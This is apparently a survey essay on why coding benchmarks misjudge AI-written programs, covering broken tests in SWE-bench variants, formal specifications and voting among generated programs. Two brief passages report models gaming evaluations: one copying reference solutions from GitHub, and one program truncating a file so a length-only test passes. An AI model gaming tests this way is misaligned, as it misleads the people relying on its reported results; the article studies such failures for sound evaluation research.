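In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task inside its project and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4%). In the second, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation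 it had made five months earlier. The 27.4% and 34.1% are shares of all 731 tasks, unlike the 59.4% from February, but neither includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

Over eight months, the best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If no program could pass a broken task, and 30% of the tasks were broken, the highest possible score would be 70%. The models must therefore have passed many broken tasks. The minimum number follows from OpenAI's figures:

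| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks broken mainly because tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Remaining broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Tasks described as "broken" can have opposite faults. Some have tests that check too little, so incomplete programs pass and the score goes up. The other 26 or 36 have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, and a model that passed every other task would still have these left to pass. Such faults make a task harder but not always impossible, because a model may happen to make the same choice as the original developer.

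On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 top-scoring systems solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. At that rate, a model would pass about 56 of the 180 tasks that the engineers considered broken for reasons other than weak tests. A model needs to pass at least 36 of them to score 80.3%, so that score is possible without cheating.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. Without access to GitHub, it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

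### Instructions that say too little or too much

Dan and colleagues reviewed and repaired the public set of SWE-bench Pro. They found that in 141 tasks the main fault was a test that required something the instructions didn't mention. In another 15, the instructions contradicted the tests. Together these make up 21.3% of the tasks, even though people had added requirements to prevent such problems.

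One of these tasks is to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Two of the systems tested wrote programs that did this and reported "Sample.app". The correct output according to the test is "Sample", because the reference solution removes ".app", a step that wasn't in the instructions.

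The instructions for another 22 tasks gave away too much. One set specified which block of code to update and in which function. This mistake is easy to make when writing requirements from a finished solution, because a description of what the program should do can turn into a description of how someone wrote it. The task then mostly measures whether a model can follow directions.

More text also doesn't help when the tests are weak. For 34 tasks, the main fault was that the tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details. In one task that adds a cache (a store of recent results), the tests covered only the error cases, so a program that never stored or found anything would pass.

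Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes the tests and every other solution fails. To get closer to this, they revised the instructions to state each behaviour that the tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it. With one small exception, they left the tests unchanged and discarded tasks whose tests needed fixing. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a program from the revised instructions. The researchers kept the revision only if that program passed the hidden tests.

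They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Of the repairs, 228 concerned the grading software or the environment in which the code runs, not the descriptions. But changes to the wording could have a large effect. None of the five systems shown for the Mac task had solved it before, but all five did once the instructions stated that the program should remove ".app".

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the repaired benchmark, so the tests can be rejecting very few of its correct programs. The score isn't evidence that the tests reject incorrect programs, because weak tests would also produce a high score. The second engineer's attempt confirms that someone can write an accepted program from the instructions, but it doesn't show that the tests rarely reject correct programs. If they rejected 30% of them, a correct program from the engineer would still have a 70% chance of passing.

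### Loosening the tests

The alternative is to keep the description as it is and make the tests accept more programs. In the task django-16667, a date field on a web form crashes when someone submits an enormous year, month or day. To resolve the issue as written, a patch only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

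Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests for tasks they had flagged in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code, and they had to pass the reference solution and the patches that had passed the original tests. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the 30 top-scoring systems, and 61% passed. If all the patches that now passed were correct, each system would solve 33 to 60 more of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

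But loosening a test can also let wrong patches pass. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of the patches that now passed were for five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related case that the original test covered, so the original test had correctly rejected them.

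The same thing can happen when a test really is too strict. For one pylint task, the loosened test accepts any absolute folder path that contains "pylint". A program that used `/tmp/pylint` would pass, though nothing in the issue supports that choice. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that were correct. The 32-point gap between the two groups suggests that many of the flagged tests rejected correct patches, but the researchers inspected too few patches to determine how many.

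### Wrong programs that pass

On some benchmarks, tests accept incorrect programs at least as often as they reject correct ones. Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 programs that had passed and found that 1,545 of them violated the task's requirements.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Passing programs | Found faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Pull requests | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
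| SWE-bench Pro | Project history, reviewed by people | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The overall share mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the programs and 80% of the faulty ones. Without it, the share falls to 18.6%.

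One DeepSWE task adds a feature to a programming language so that `a[::-1] = b` copies the elements of list b into list a in reverse order. A model's program copied them one at a time, which works if a and b are separate lists, as they were in all the official tests. But if a is [1, 2, 3] and someone writes `a[::-1] = a`, the program first overwrites the 3 with 1, and later reads that 1 back as if it were the original value. The result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1].

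Another program looks more like cheating. It had to produce a compressed file smaller than an earlier one. When the file came out too large, the program cut off the end, which ruined the file. The official test compared only the lengths, so the program passed.

The number of faulty programs found depends on the search method. In a reduced version of the procedure, TestJack examines a few programs per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, this version rejected 1,822 programs, while the full procedure rejected 1,240. Only about half of the 1,822 were also rejected by the full procedure. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear descriptions. The reduced version applies a test to many programs without reconsidering whether the description justifies rejecting each one. For the same set of programs, the estimated share of false acceptances is therefore 43.5% with the full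 procedure and 64.0% with the reduced one.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified without first looking at the systems' patches. GPT-5 wrote tests for code related to the original change. It then made subtly wrong versions of the reference solution and added tests to catch the ones that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

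GPT-5 could see the reference solution, so some of its tests required the same incidental choices as that solution. SWE-ABS has steps meant to remove such tests, but when Yu and colleagues read the results for all 500 tasks, they still found 53 with tests tied to the reference. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that the figure is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

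Yu and colleagues revised the tests for those 53 tasks before calculating their main results. Without the 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, so the revised tests must account for the other 501. The 53 tasks therefore produce 22.9% of all rejections, although they are 10.6% of the tasks. They may offer more opportunities for mistakes, or some of the revised tests may still be too strict.

### How one repair causes the other error

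Let A(T) be the set of programs that pass the tests T. If a benchmark's designers add further tests T′ that every program must also pass, then

$$A(T \cup T') \subseteq A(T)$$

Adding tests can only reduce the number of accepted programs or leave it unchanged, as Wu and colleagues note. Extra tests can therefore remove false acceptances but not false rejections, and they may add new false rejections. Loosening a test has the opposite effect, because it can only enlarge the set of accepted programs.

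To reject fewer correct patches and accept fewer faulty ones, a benchmark must both relax overly exact requirements and test more inputs. For the Django date field, a tester could stop requiring the result "0-0-0" and instead check that the field doesn't crash when the year, month or day is enormous. The test would then accept a patch that returns the submitted values, but catch one that handles a large year and still crashes on a large month.

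Adding tests requires knowing which programs are correct, and an issue often doesn't make that clear. Yu and colleagues describe an example where Django must pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that must contain text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number. The original test used only a text password, and SWE-ABS added a test with a number.

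Yu and colleagues count the 25 patches as wrong, which is reasonable if Django should accept a number as a password. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the conversion might equally be an optional precaution. The new test removes 25 false acceptances if the conversion is required, but creates 25 false rejections if it is optional.

People who examine such cases often can't decide whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study called PatchDiff, which compared 877 passing patches with the reference solutions and found suspicious differences in the behaviour of 260. The researchers inspected 77 of these, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and were uncertain about the other 51.

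### Tasks written from scratch

After the July audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models. DeepSWE, from the same month, is an example. Its 113 tasks have descriptions, reference solutions and tests written for the benchmark, so nobody has to reconstruct the requirements from an old discussion. But this does not seem to have solved the problem of weak tests, given the 43.5% in TestJack's audit. TestJack examined only programs that had passed, so it is still unclear whether DeepSWE rejects fewer correct programs than benchmarks taken from project histories.

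*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) has 80 coding tasks, 22 of them set in projects invented for the benchmark. Some of its requests leave out details on purpose. One is to find out whether a new version of a shop's checkout text did better in an experiment, but it doesn't explain how to exclude purchases that came too late to count. The model has to work out the rule from the project's files, which is fair as long as the files support only one rule.

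The benchmark includes a task only if the reference solution gets full marks and the unchanged project scores at most 0.3 out of 1. These requirements ensure that the task is possible and that there is something left to do, but they can't show whether the tests would reject a different correct solution.

In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models write tasks for each other. One model adds a feature to a real project and writes tests for it. It then hides a bug in the feature and writes secret tests that fail because of the bug. For the task to count, a fresh run of the same model must repair the bug using only what the opponent will see. The opponent then reviews the code without being told that it contains a bug, and wins if its revised version passes all the tests.

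In 158 rounds, the opponent's code failed only the secret tests. Minn and colleagues inspected 50 of these failures. The opponent had missed the bug in 45, the tests had rejected a valid repair in 3, and 2 were ambiguous. The three valid repairs came from two tasks about login tokens, whose tests accepted only one type of error or option.

This gives a rate of 6% among rejected programs, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 2.1% to 16.2%. The tests accepted 1,037 programs and rejected 158. If 6% of those 158 were valid repairs, the tests wrongly rejected 9 or 10 programs. That would be about 0.9% of all correct programs, assuming that the accepted ones were all correct.

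These tasks leave less room for different solutions than most issues do, because the feature already exists and the opponent only has to restore behaviour that the first model broke. The trial repair also removes some tasks whose secret tests depend on unstated details. This check is probably weaker than the blind attempt by a second engineer in SWE-Bench Pro V2, because a fresh run of the same model is likely to make many of the same choices as the run that wrote the tests.

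## Can a formal specification take the place of a reference answer?

Many of the unfair tests in software projects enforce choices that a developer made in one finished solution. A formal specification can avoid this because its author describes what all correct outputs have in common, using a logical language that a computer can check. It usually has two parts. The precondition is the condition that an input must meet to be valid, and the postcondition is the condition that the program's output must then meet to be correct.

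### A postcondition for the running example

For "Return a positive element of a list", call the list xs and the output r. The specification is

$$\text{precondition: } \exists x \in xs.\ x > 0 \qquad\quad \text{postcondition: } r \in xs \ \wedge\ r > 0$$

The precondition requires the list to contain a positive element, and the postcondition requires the output to be in the list and greater than zero. For [1, -1, 3], the postcondition accepts 1 and 3 and rejects -1 and 7. On the 26 lists discussed earlier, it accepts all 4,096 correct functions. The description is as inexact as before, but this causes no problem because the postcondition accepts every right answer rather than only one.

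A hand-written checker applies the same condition to one output at a time. With a formal specification, a verifier (a tool that checks proofs about code) can also establish that a program meets the condition on every valid input. This is easy for the program that searches from the end of the list. It returns a number only after finding it in xs and checking that it is greater than zero, and the precondition guarantees that the search finds such a number before the list runs out. This argument holds for lists of any length. It fails for the program that returns the first element, because the precondition doesn't imply that the first element is positive.

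A postcondition can also state conditions that take a lot of computation to check. For a shortest route, it only needs to state that the output is a valid route and that no valid route is shorter. But checking an output directly against this formula would require going through every route, so the formula is more useful for proofs than for tests.

### Sound and complete specifications

A formal specification F has its own input-output relation, $R_F$, which contains the pairs that satisfy both the precondition and the postcondition. The specification is sound if it admits only intended behaviour and complete if it admits all intended behaviour:

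$$\text{sound: } R_F \subseteq R_d \qquad\quad \text{complete: } R_d \subseteq R_F$$

Here $R_d$ is again the relation of the task description. The table keeps the precondition from above and varies the postcondition.

| Postcondition | Sound? | Complete? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| r is in xs and r > 0 | yes | yes | accepts exactly the correct programs |
| r > 0 | no | yes | accepts a program that always returns 7 |
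| r is the first positive element of xs | yes | no | rejects the program that returns the last positive element |
| r is the first element of xs | no | no | for [-4, 6], accepts -4 and rejects 6 |

An unsound postcondition accepts some incorrect programs, and an incomplete one rejects some correct programs. The postcondition in the third row has the same flaw as a test taken from a reference solution, because it fixes a choice that the task leaves open. A formal specification therefore helps with inexact tasks only if its author leaves that choice open.

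Preconditions have the reverse effects. A precondition that requires the first element to be positive is incomplete because it excludes valid inputs such as [-4, 6], and the wrong program that returns the first element now has a valid proof. A precondition that admits every list is unsound. No output is correct for [-1, -2], so no program can meet the specification, and correct code fails.

Authors use "sound" and "complete" differently. Agarwal and colleagues use them as above. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) follow the usual meanings for preconditions but reverse them for postconditions, calling a specification complete if it admits no invalid solution. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) measure "bug-completeness", the share of deliberately broken programs that a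 postcondition detects, which is closer to soundness. Below, a specification is sound if it admits nothing incorrect and complete if it admits everything correct, even where the cited authors use the terms differently.

### Why nobody can prove that the formula matches the text

A proof can relate a program to a formula or one formula to another, but it can't relate either to a task description in ordinary language, because the behavior the description stands for is fully specified only in its author's mind. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs and point out that nobody can test directly whether a program belongs to it. Translating the description into a second formula and proving the two equivalent doesn't show that either matches the intent, because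 both may contain the same misreading.

In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write each postcondition in two forms, one for proofs and one for running on tests, and proved that the forms agree. Experts reviewed 300 of these problems and found nine in which both forms contained the same misunderstanding.

The verifier doesn't take the task description as input, so it can't detect a mismatch between the description and the specification. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a sorting specification that requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. They also use 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of text and specification, and the verifier accepts the code in all of them.

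A formal specification of an ambiguous task has to fix one reading, which may be the wrong one. For "find three distinct elements that sum to zero", the formula has to require either different positions or different values. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, therefore propose giving the user two formulas, the most likely one that the code satisfies and the most likely one that it violates. For a program that returns (-1, -1, 2), the first formula would require different positions and the second different values, and the user could choose between them.

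Councilman and colleagues also leave the decision to the user. Their system, Astrogator, checks code written in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. It expresses the request in a formal language that resembles English, and once the user confirms this version, it compares the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures don't measure how often users would notice a mistake in the formal version.

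### Testing a specification with right and wrong answers

Nobody can prove that a formal specification matches an informal task description, but one example can show that it doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues built Verus-SpecGym (May 2026) on this idea. Models write specifications for 581 Codeforces problems in Verus, a verification system for the programming language Rust, and the benchmark tests each specification with examples. The precondition must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, and the postcondition must accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

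Official tests supply the valid inputs and right outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from "hacks", in which one contestant submits an input meant to break another's program. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the precondition must reject it. If the input is valid, the postcondition must accept or reject the program's output as the site's checker does. So even on inexact problems, the outputs labelled wrong are incorrect, not just different from a reference output. An average problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

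Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each example. If neither proof succeeds, the system translates the specification into an ordinary program and runs it on the example. A specification passes only if every verdict is right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passing specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three models with public weights did so for 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile.

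The wrong answers in the tests make a large difference to the score. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only inputs and outputs that a specification should accept. About a quarter of its specifications that would have passed those tests also accepted something they should have rejected.

The model's mistake on one problem is typical. The task is to divide the whole numbers from l to r into pairs so that the numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1, and any valid division is allowed. The model's postcondition only required that the numbers in a pair are not both even, so for the numbers 3 to 6 it accepted the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 5), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

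Another problem requires four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area, and again allows any solution. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required a rectangle but not the smallest ratio. With sticks of lengths 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, it would accept a 2 × 8 rectangle, whose ratio is 25, although a 1 × 2 rectangle has a ratio of 18. Other specifications left out a guarantee about the input from the problem statement, and a few rejected correct answers.

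Of the 581 problems, 489 are exact, meaning that every input has one right output, and the other 92 (15.8%) are inexact. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 197 of the exact problems (40%) and 48 of the inexact ones (52%). Inexact problems may be harder in other ways, but these results are no evidence that specifications are easier for models to write when several answers are right.

The tests may also miss some overly strict postconditions. If all the correct outputs for the running example came from a program that searches from the front, the postcondition "r is the first positive element" would pass. Outputs from unsuccessful hacks add some variety, but they can't cover every choice.

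Asking a model to judge the specification is less reliable than running these tests. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 specifications it had written that compiled but failed a test.

### Writing specifications compared with writing code

The same model often writes correct code for a problem whose specification it gets wrong. Because their tests could have rejected correct code for inexact problems, Agarwal and colleagues checked this on exact ones. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 of 187 such problems in Python.

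VeriContest, also from May 2026, compares how well models write code and specifications, using 1,006 contest problems with expert-reviewed specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.16%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.43% on code and 27.24% on specifications.

Much of this gap comes from unfamiliar notation. Syntax errors account for 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications, or about 31% of all the problems. These errors do little harm because the verifier reports them at once. Of the roughly 694 specifications with valid syntax, about 119 (17%) had the wrong meaning, most of them only in the precondition. For Claude Opus 4.7 the share was about 58%, so a specification that compiles can still describe the task wrongly.

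Training can quickly improve these scores. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write specifications in Lean, a language for formal proofs. They rewarded specifications that gave the right verdicts on test cases and that other models approved. The share of problems with at least one accepted specification in four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%. But a specification can pass these checks and still be wrong. Experts reviewed 300 problems that had passed similar checks, and 22 needed corrections to the specification or the program.

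People make such mistakes too, even when they work carefully. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of VeriContest's own specifications (13.1%). They found 60 of the faults by turning postconditions into programs and running them on wrong answers, and the rest through human review. One postcondition set conditions for a two-number answer but also allowed an empty answer when a solution existed, so a program could satisfy the specification by returning nothing, as in the sorting example.

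### Formalising the task in two languages

If no reference is available, one can ask a model for many specifications and choose the most common one, but models tend to repeat their mistakes. HumanEval's task 135 is to find the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or return -1 if there is none. Of the 30 specifications Qwen3.6-Flash wrote for this task, only five were correct. Eight wrongly allowed -1 for every list, so a vote would choose that version.

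Dai, Liu and colleagues try to prevent this in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (October 2026) by making the model write the specification in two deliberately different languages. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, cuts these formulas into pieces. The pieces become the vocabulary of two small languages, which can both express all ten formulas but have to build them differently.
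3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. The solver compares them across the languages. The method accepts a specification only if it is provably equivalent to one in the other language.

In the running example, the first language might have a single piece for "r is in xs and …", which the model completes with "r > 0". The second might have separate pieces for "r is in xs", "r > 0" and "and". Both can express the right postcondition, but the model can't convert one version into the other just by renaming the pieces.

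Dai, Liu and colleagues tested three model settings on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. They compared the method with voting and with a round trip, which translates a specification into English and back, then keeps the original if the result is equivalent to it. The figures below are averages over the three settings.

| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct |
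|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages | 29.8% | 60.3% | 8.8% | 56.6% |
| Voting | 73.3% | 52.4% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| Round trip | 64.6% | 49.3% | 52.0% | 28.2% |

The method helps mostly because it often returns no specification. With every task weighted equally, it returns a correct specification for roughly 15% of the HumanEval+ tasks and a wrong one for another 15%, while voting returns a correct one for about 24% and a wrong one for 49%. The method is the better choice for someone who wants to rely on an accepted specification, but about half of the specifications it returns are still wrong.

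Writing specifications in two languages reduces shared mistakes only modestly. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications were equivalent in 25.2% of cases when they were in the same language and 21.9% when they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. The specifications in both languages come from the same ten formulas, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of those formulas was correct.

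The evaluation can also reject a correct specification when the task is inexact. Dai, Liu and colleagues made buggy versions of correct programs, treated every output that differed from the reference as wrong, and counted a specification as sound if it caught every buggy version. In the running example, a version that returns the last positive element would count as buggy, and the correct postcondition would fail the evaluation because it accepts that version. LiveCodeBench leaves out inexact problems, so this probably affects few results, but the experiment gives little evidence of how the method would work on such problems.

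Amster and colleagues translate only one way. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the task description, and a second model compares that description with the task description. On specifications for textbook programs, this method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and approved 91.7% of the faithful specifications. The mismatches came from deliberate edits, which may be easier to spot than a model's own misreading. With the strongest judge model they tested, the method had almost no advantage over directly asking a model whether the specification matched the task.

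### Does the error only move from the code to the specification?

Dai, Liu and colleagues write that generating a specification "only relocates the trust problem". In an example from VeriContest, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. It wrote a correct program and a valid proof, but its postcondition only required the result to have two elements, so a program that always returns [5, 5] would also satisfy the specification.

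A specification that may itself be wrong can still help if its errors fall on different tasks from the code's errors. Suppose a model writes wrong code for 10 of 100 tasks and an unsound specification for 10. If the mistakes are independent, only about one task has both, and the specifications catch the other nine wrong programs. But all ten wrong programs may pass if both mistakes come from misreading the same ten task descriptions.

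The buggy programs in Dai, Liu and colleagues' experiment came from another model or from contestants, so they are close to the favourable case. Specifications that the two-language method accepted, and that allowed every reference output, caught 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench. A specification with a gap can therefore still catch most bugs, so model-written postconditions could also be used to choose among generated programs, as an alternative to triangulation. The figures don't show what happens when one model misreads the task and writes both the code and the specification from that misreading.

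Another argument for specifications is that people can review them more easily than code. This is true of "r is in xs and r > 0", but less so of the specifications in VeriContest, where the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33. The benefit is clearer for a benchmark than for a single program, because designers can review a specification once and use it to mark every model's answers. Xie and colleagues' experts spent about seven minutes per problem on this review, on top of the time needed to write the specification, program and proof.

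A benchmark can benefit from formal specifications without using proofs. Xie and colleagues could turn 85% of their postconditions into programs that check outputs and accept several right answers. These checkers still need good test inputs. A proof would remove that need, but proofs are much harder to get. GPT-5.5 proved only 13.82% of VeriContest's correct programs at the first attempt. On a sample of 200, it reached 48.5% after up to ten rounds of corrections. It succeeded in only 6.76% of its attempts to write the specification, the code and the proof together.

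Both benchmarks use contest problems, which already come with careful descriptions of their inputs and outputs. Issues in software projects rarely include such descriptions. To specify the fix for pyreverse, the tool that ignored type hints, someone would first have to define what makes a class diagram correct, but the user who reported the problem gave only an example of how one line should look.

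## Can agreement among many generated programs replace tests?

Most people who ask a model for code, like the user who reported the pyreverse problem, have neither a specification nor tests. They can still have the model write the program ten or thirty times, run each version on the same inputs, and compare the outputs. A computer can produce these inputs by the thousand, and the comparison doesn't require expected answers.

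Valentin and colleagues define incoherence as the probability that two programs written for the same description give different outputs on a random input. If incoherence is high, many of the programs must differ from the reference solution, even if nobody has one to compare them with. But differing from the reference solution proves a program wrong only if the description is exact.

### Incoherence and error

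Let p and q be two programs that a model writes independently for the same description, X a random input, and f the reference solution. The error E and the incoherence I are

$$E = P\big(p(X) \neq f(X)\big) \qquad\quad I = P\big(p(X) \neq q(X)\big)$$

Valentin and colleagues prove that incoherence is at most twice the error:

$$I \leq 2E$$

If p and q give different outputs on some input, at least one of them differs from the reference f there, because f gives only one output on that input. The probability I that p and q differ is therefore at most the probability that p differs from f plus the probability that q differs from f. Both of these probabilities equal E, because p and q come from the same model and the same description, so I ≤ 2E.

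If two programs disagree 30% of the time, their average error rate must be at least 15%, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. One can measure their disagreement without knowing f, the function they should compute.

Low incoherence does not guarantee low error. Suppose 90% of a model's programs share a mistake that affects every input, and the rest match the reference. Two randomly chosen programs then differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the theorem only shows that the error is at least 9%, when it is actually 90%. If all the programs share the mistake, incoherence is zero and the error is 100%.

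### How many errors it detects

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers made 1,000 inputs per task by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs, and ran two randomly chosen programs on each. They then counted the tasks on which some output differed from the reference solution's, and how many of these also had a disagreement between two of the model's programs.

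Averaged over the models, disagreements revealed 69% of these tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the mean error was 19% for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with the usual 30% and 11%. Agreement therefore suggests that the programs are correct, but almost a fifth of the outputs on MBPP tasks without disagreements still differed from the reference.

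Generating more programs per task reveals more of the tasks with errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of these tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Fifty programs per task cost about $44 for the whole benchmark, compared with $9 for ten. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the programs vary more, increased detection from 54% to 81%.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, disagreement among the generated programs revealed 94% of the tasks with errors in MBPP and 92% in HumanEval, compared with 48% and 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 40% and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two Claude models had the lowest mean errors on HumanEval, about 6%, but most of their remaining errors were consistent across programs. Disagreement may therefore be least useful for the best models. Some of these consistent "errors" may be sensible programs that differ from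 an odd reference solution, such as the one for MBPP's task 294, which looks only at integers.

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by the share of tasks without any error, and again by the share without any disagreement. The two rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace reference solutions when comparing models, which would make new benchmarks much cheaper to build.

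### Correct programs that disagree

The argument for using incoherence this way assumes that if two programs behave differently on the same input, at least one must be incorrect. Valentin and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but Dai and colleagues point out that it is false when the description is inexact.

Suppose a model is asked to "Return a positive element of a list". Half of the time it generates a program that returns the first positive element, and half of the time one that returns the last. Both programs are correct, but on the input [1, -1, 3] two generated programs differ with probability 0.5, so the theorem gives an error of at least 0.25. Measured against a reference that returns 1, the error is 0.5.

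Averaged over many inputs, the disagreement is lower, because the two kinds of program differ on only 10 of the 26 lists used earlier. If all 26 are equally likely, incoherence is 0.5 × 10/26, or about 0.19. But in the study a single disagreement flags a task, and ten programs almost always include both kinds, since the chance that all ten make the same choice is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%.

The theorem still holds in this example because its proof requires only that f give one output per input, not that f be correct. The inequality therefore holds for any function in place of f, even one that always returns 7. High incoherence means that the programs can't all be close to any one function. An exact description has only one correct function, so the programs can't all be close to it, whereas programs written from an inexact description may follow different correct functions. The inequality would fail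 if E stood for the probability of an output that the description doesn't permit, because E would be 0 in the example and the inequality would become 0.5 ≤ 0.

A ranking based on incoherence therefore penalises a model for varying its correct answers. A model that always returns the first positive element has zero incoherence, while an equally good model that sometimes returns the last one appears unreliable. The high rank correlations with pass@1 can't rule this out, because two measures with the same bias can agree closely. Pass@1, as Valentin and colleagues measure it, compares outputs with a single reference, so it penalises the same variation.

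### Voting on exact tasks

Incoherence is only a warning sign, and a user still has to choose a program. The usual method is plurality voting, which runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those with identical outputs and returns a program from the largest group. Majority voting is stricter and returns a program only if the largest group contains at least half the programs.

Voting works well on exact tasks. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write 64 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. A single program was correct 30.8% of the time, while a form of voting selected a correct one for 41.2% of the problems. At least one of the 64 was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved more than half of the possible improvement.

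Such methods assume that programs can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, or, as *UCoder* (2025) puts it, "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". *CoSPlay* (2026) likewise expects correct programs to give the same outputs on all inputs. *Semantic Voting* (2026) groups two programs together only if their results match on every input, after rounding decimals to six places.

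Incorrect programs can make the same mistake, even on exact tasks. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, each write six programs per problem for easy LiveCodeBench problems. Among problems where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, five or six made the same mistake in 49% of cases for one model and 31% for the other. When the six programs came from both models, three from each, this share fell to 6%, because the models tended to make different mistakes.

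Wei and colleagues restrict their method to tasks with a single correct behaviour. On inexact tasks, mixing models could make correct programs appear wrong. If a task accepts any positive element, and one model usually returns the first while the other usually returns the last, their correct programs would disagree, and the method would treat that disagreement as a sign of error.

### Voting when the correct programs split

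Suppose a model writes ten programs for the running example, and the tester runs them on [-4, 2, 9, 6].

| What the program returns | Programs | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First positive element | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Last positive element | 2 | 6 | yes |
| Largest positive element | 2 | 9 | yes |
| First element, whatever its sign | 4 | -4 | no |

Six of the ten programs are correct, but they split into three groups of 20% each. The four wrong programs form a single group of 40%, so plurality voting returns a program that outputs -4. Majority voting returns nothing because no group reaches 50%, which avoids the error but also discards the six correct programs.

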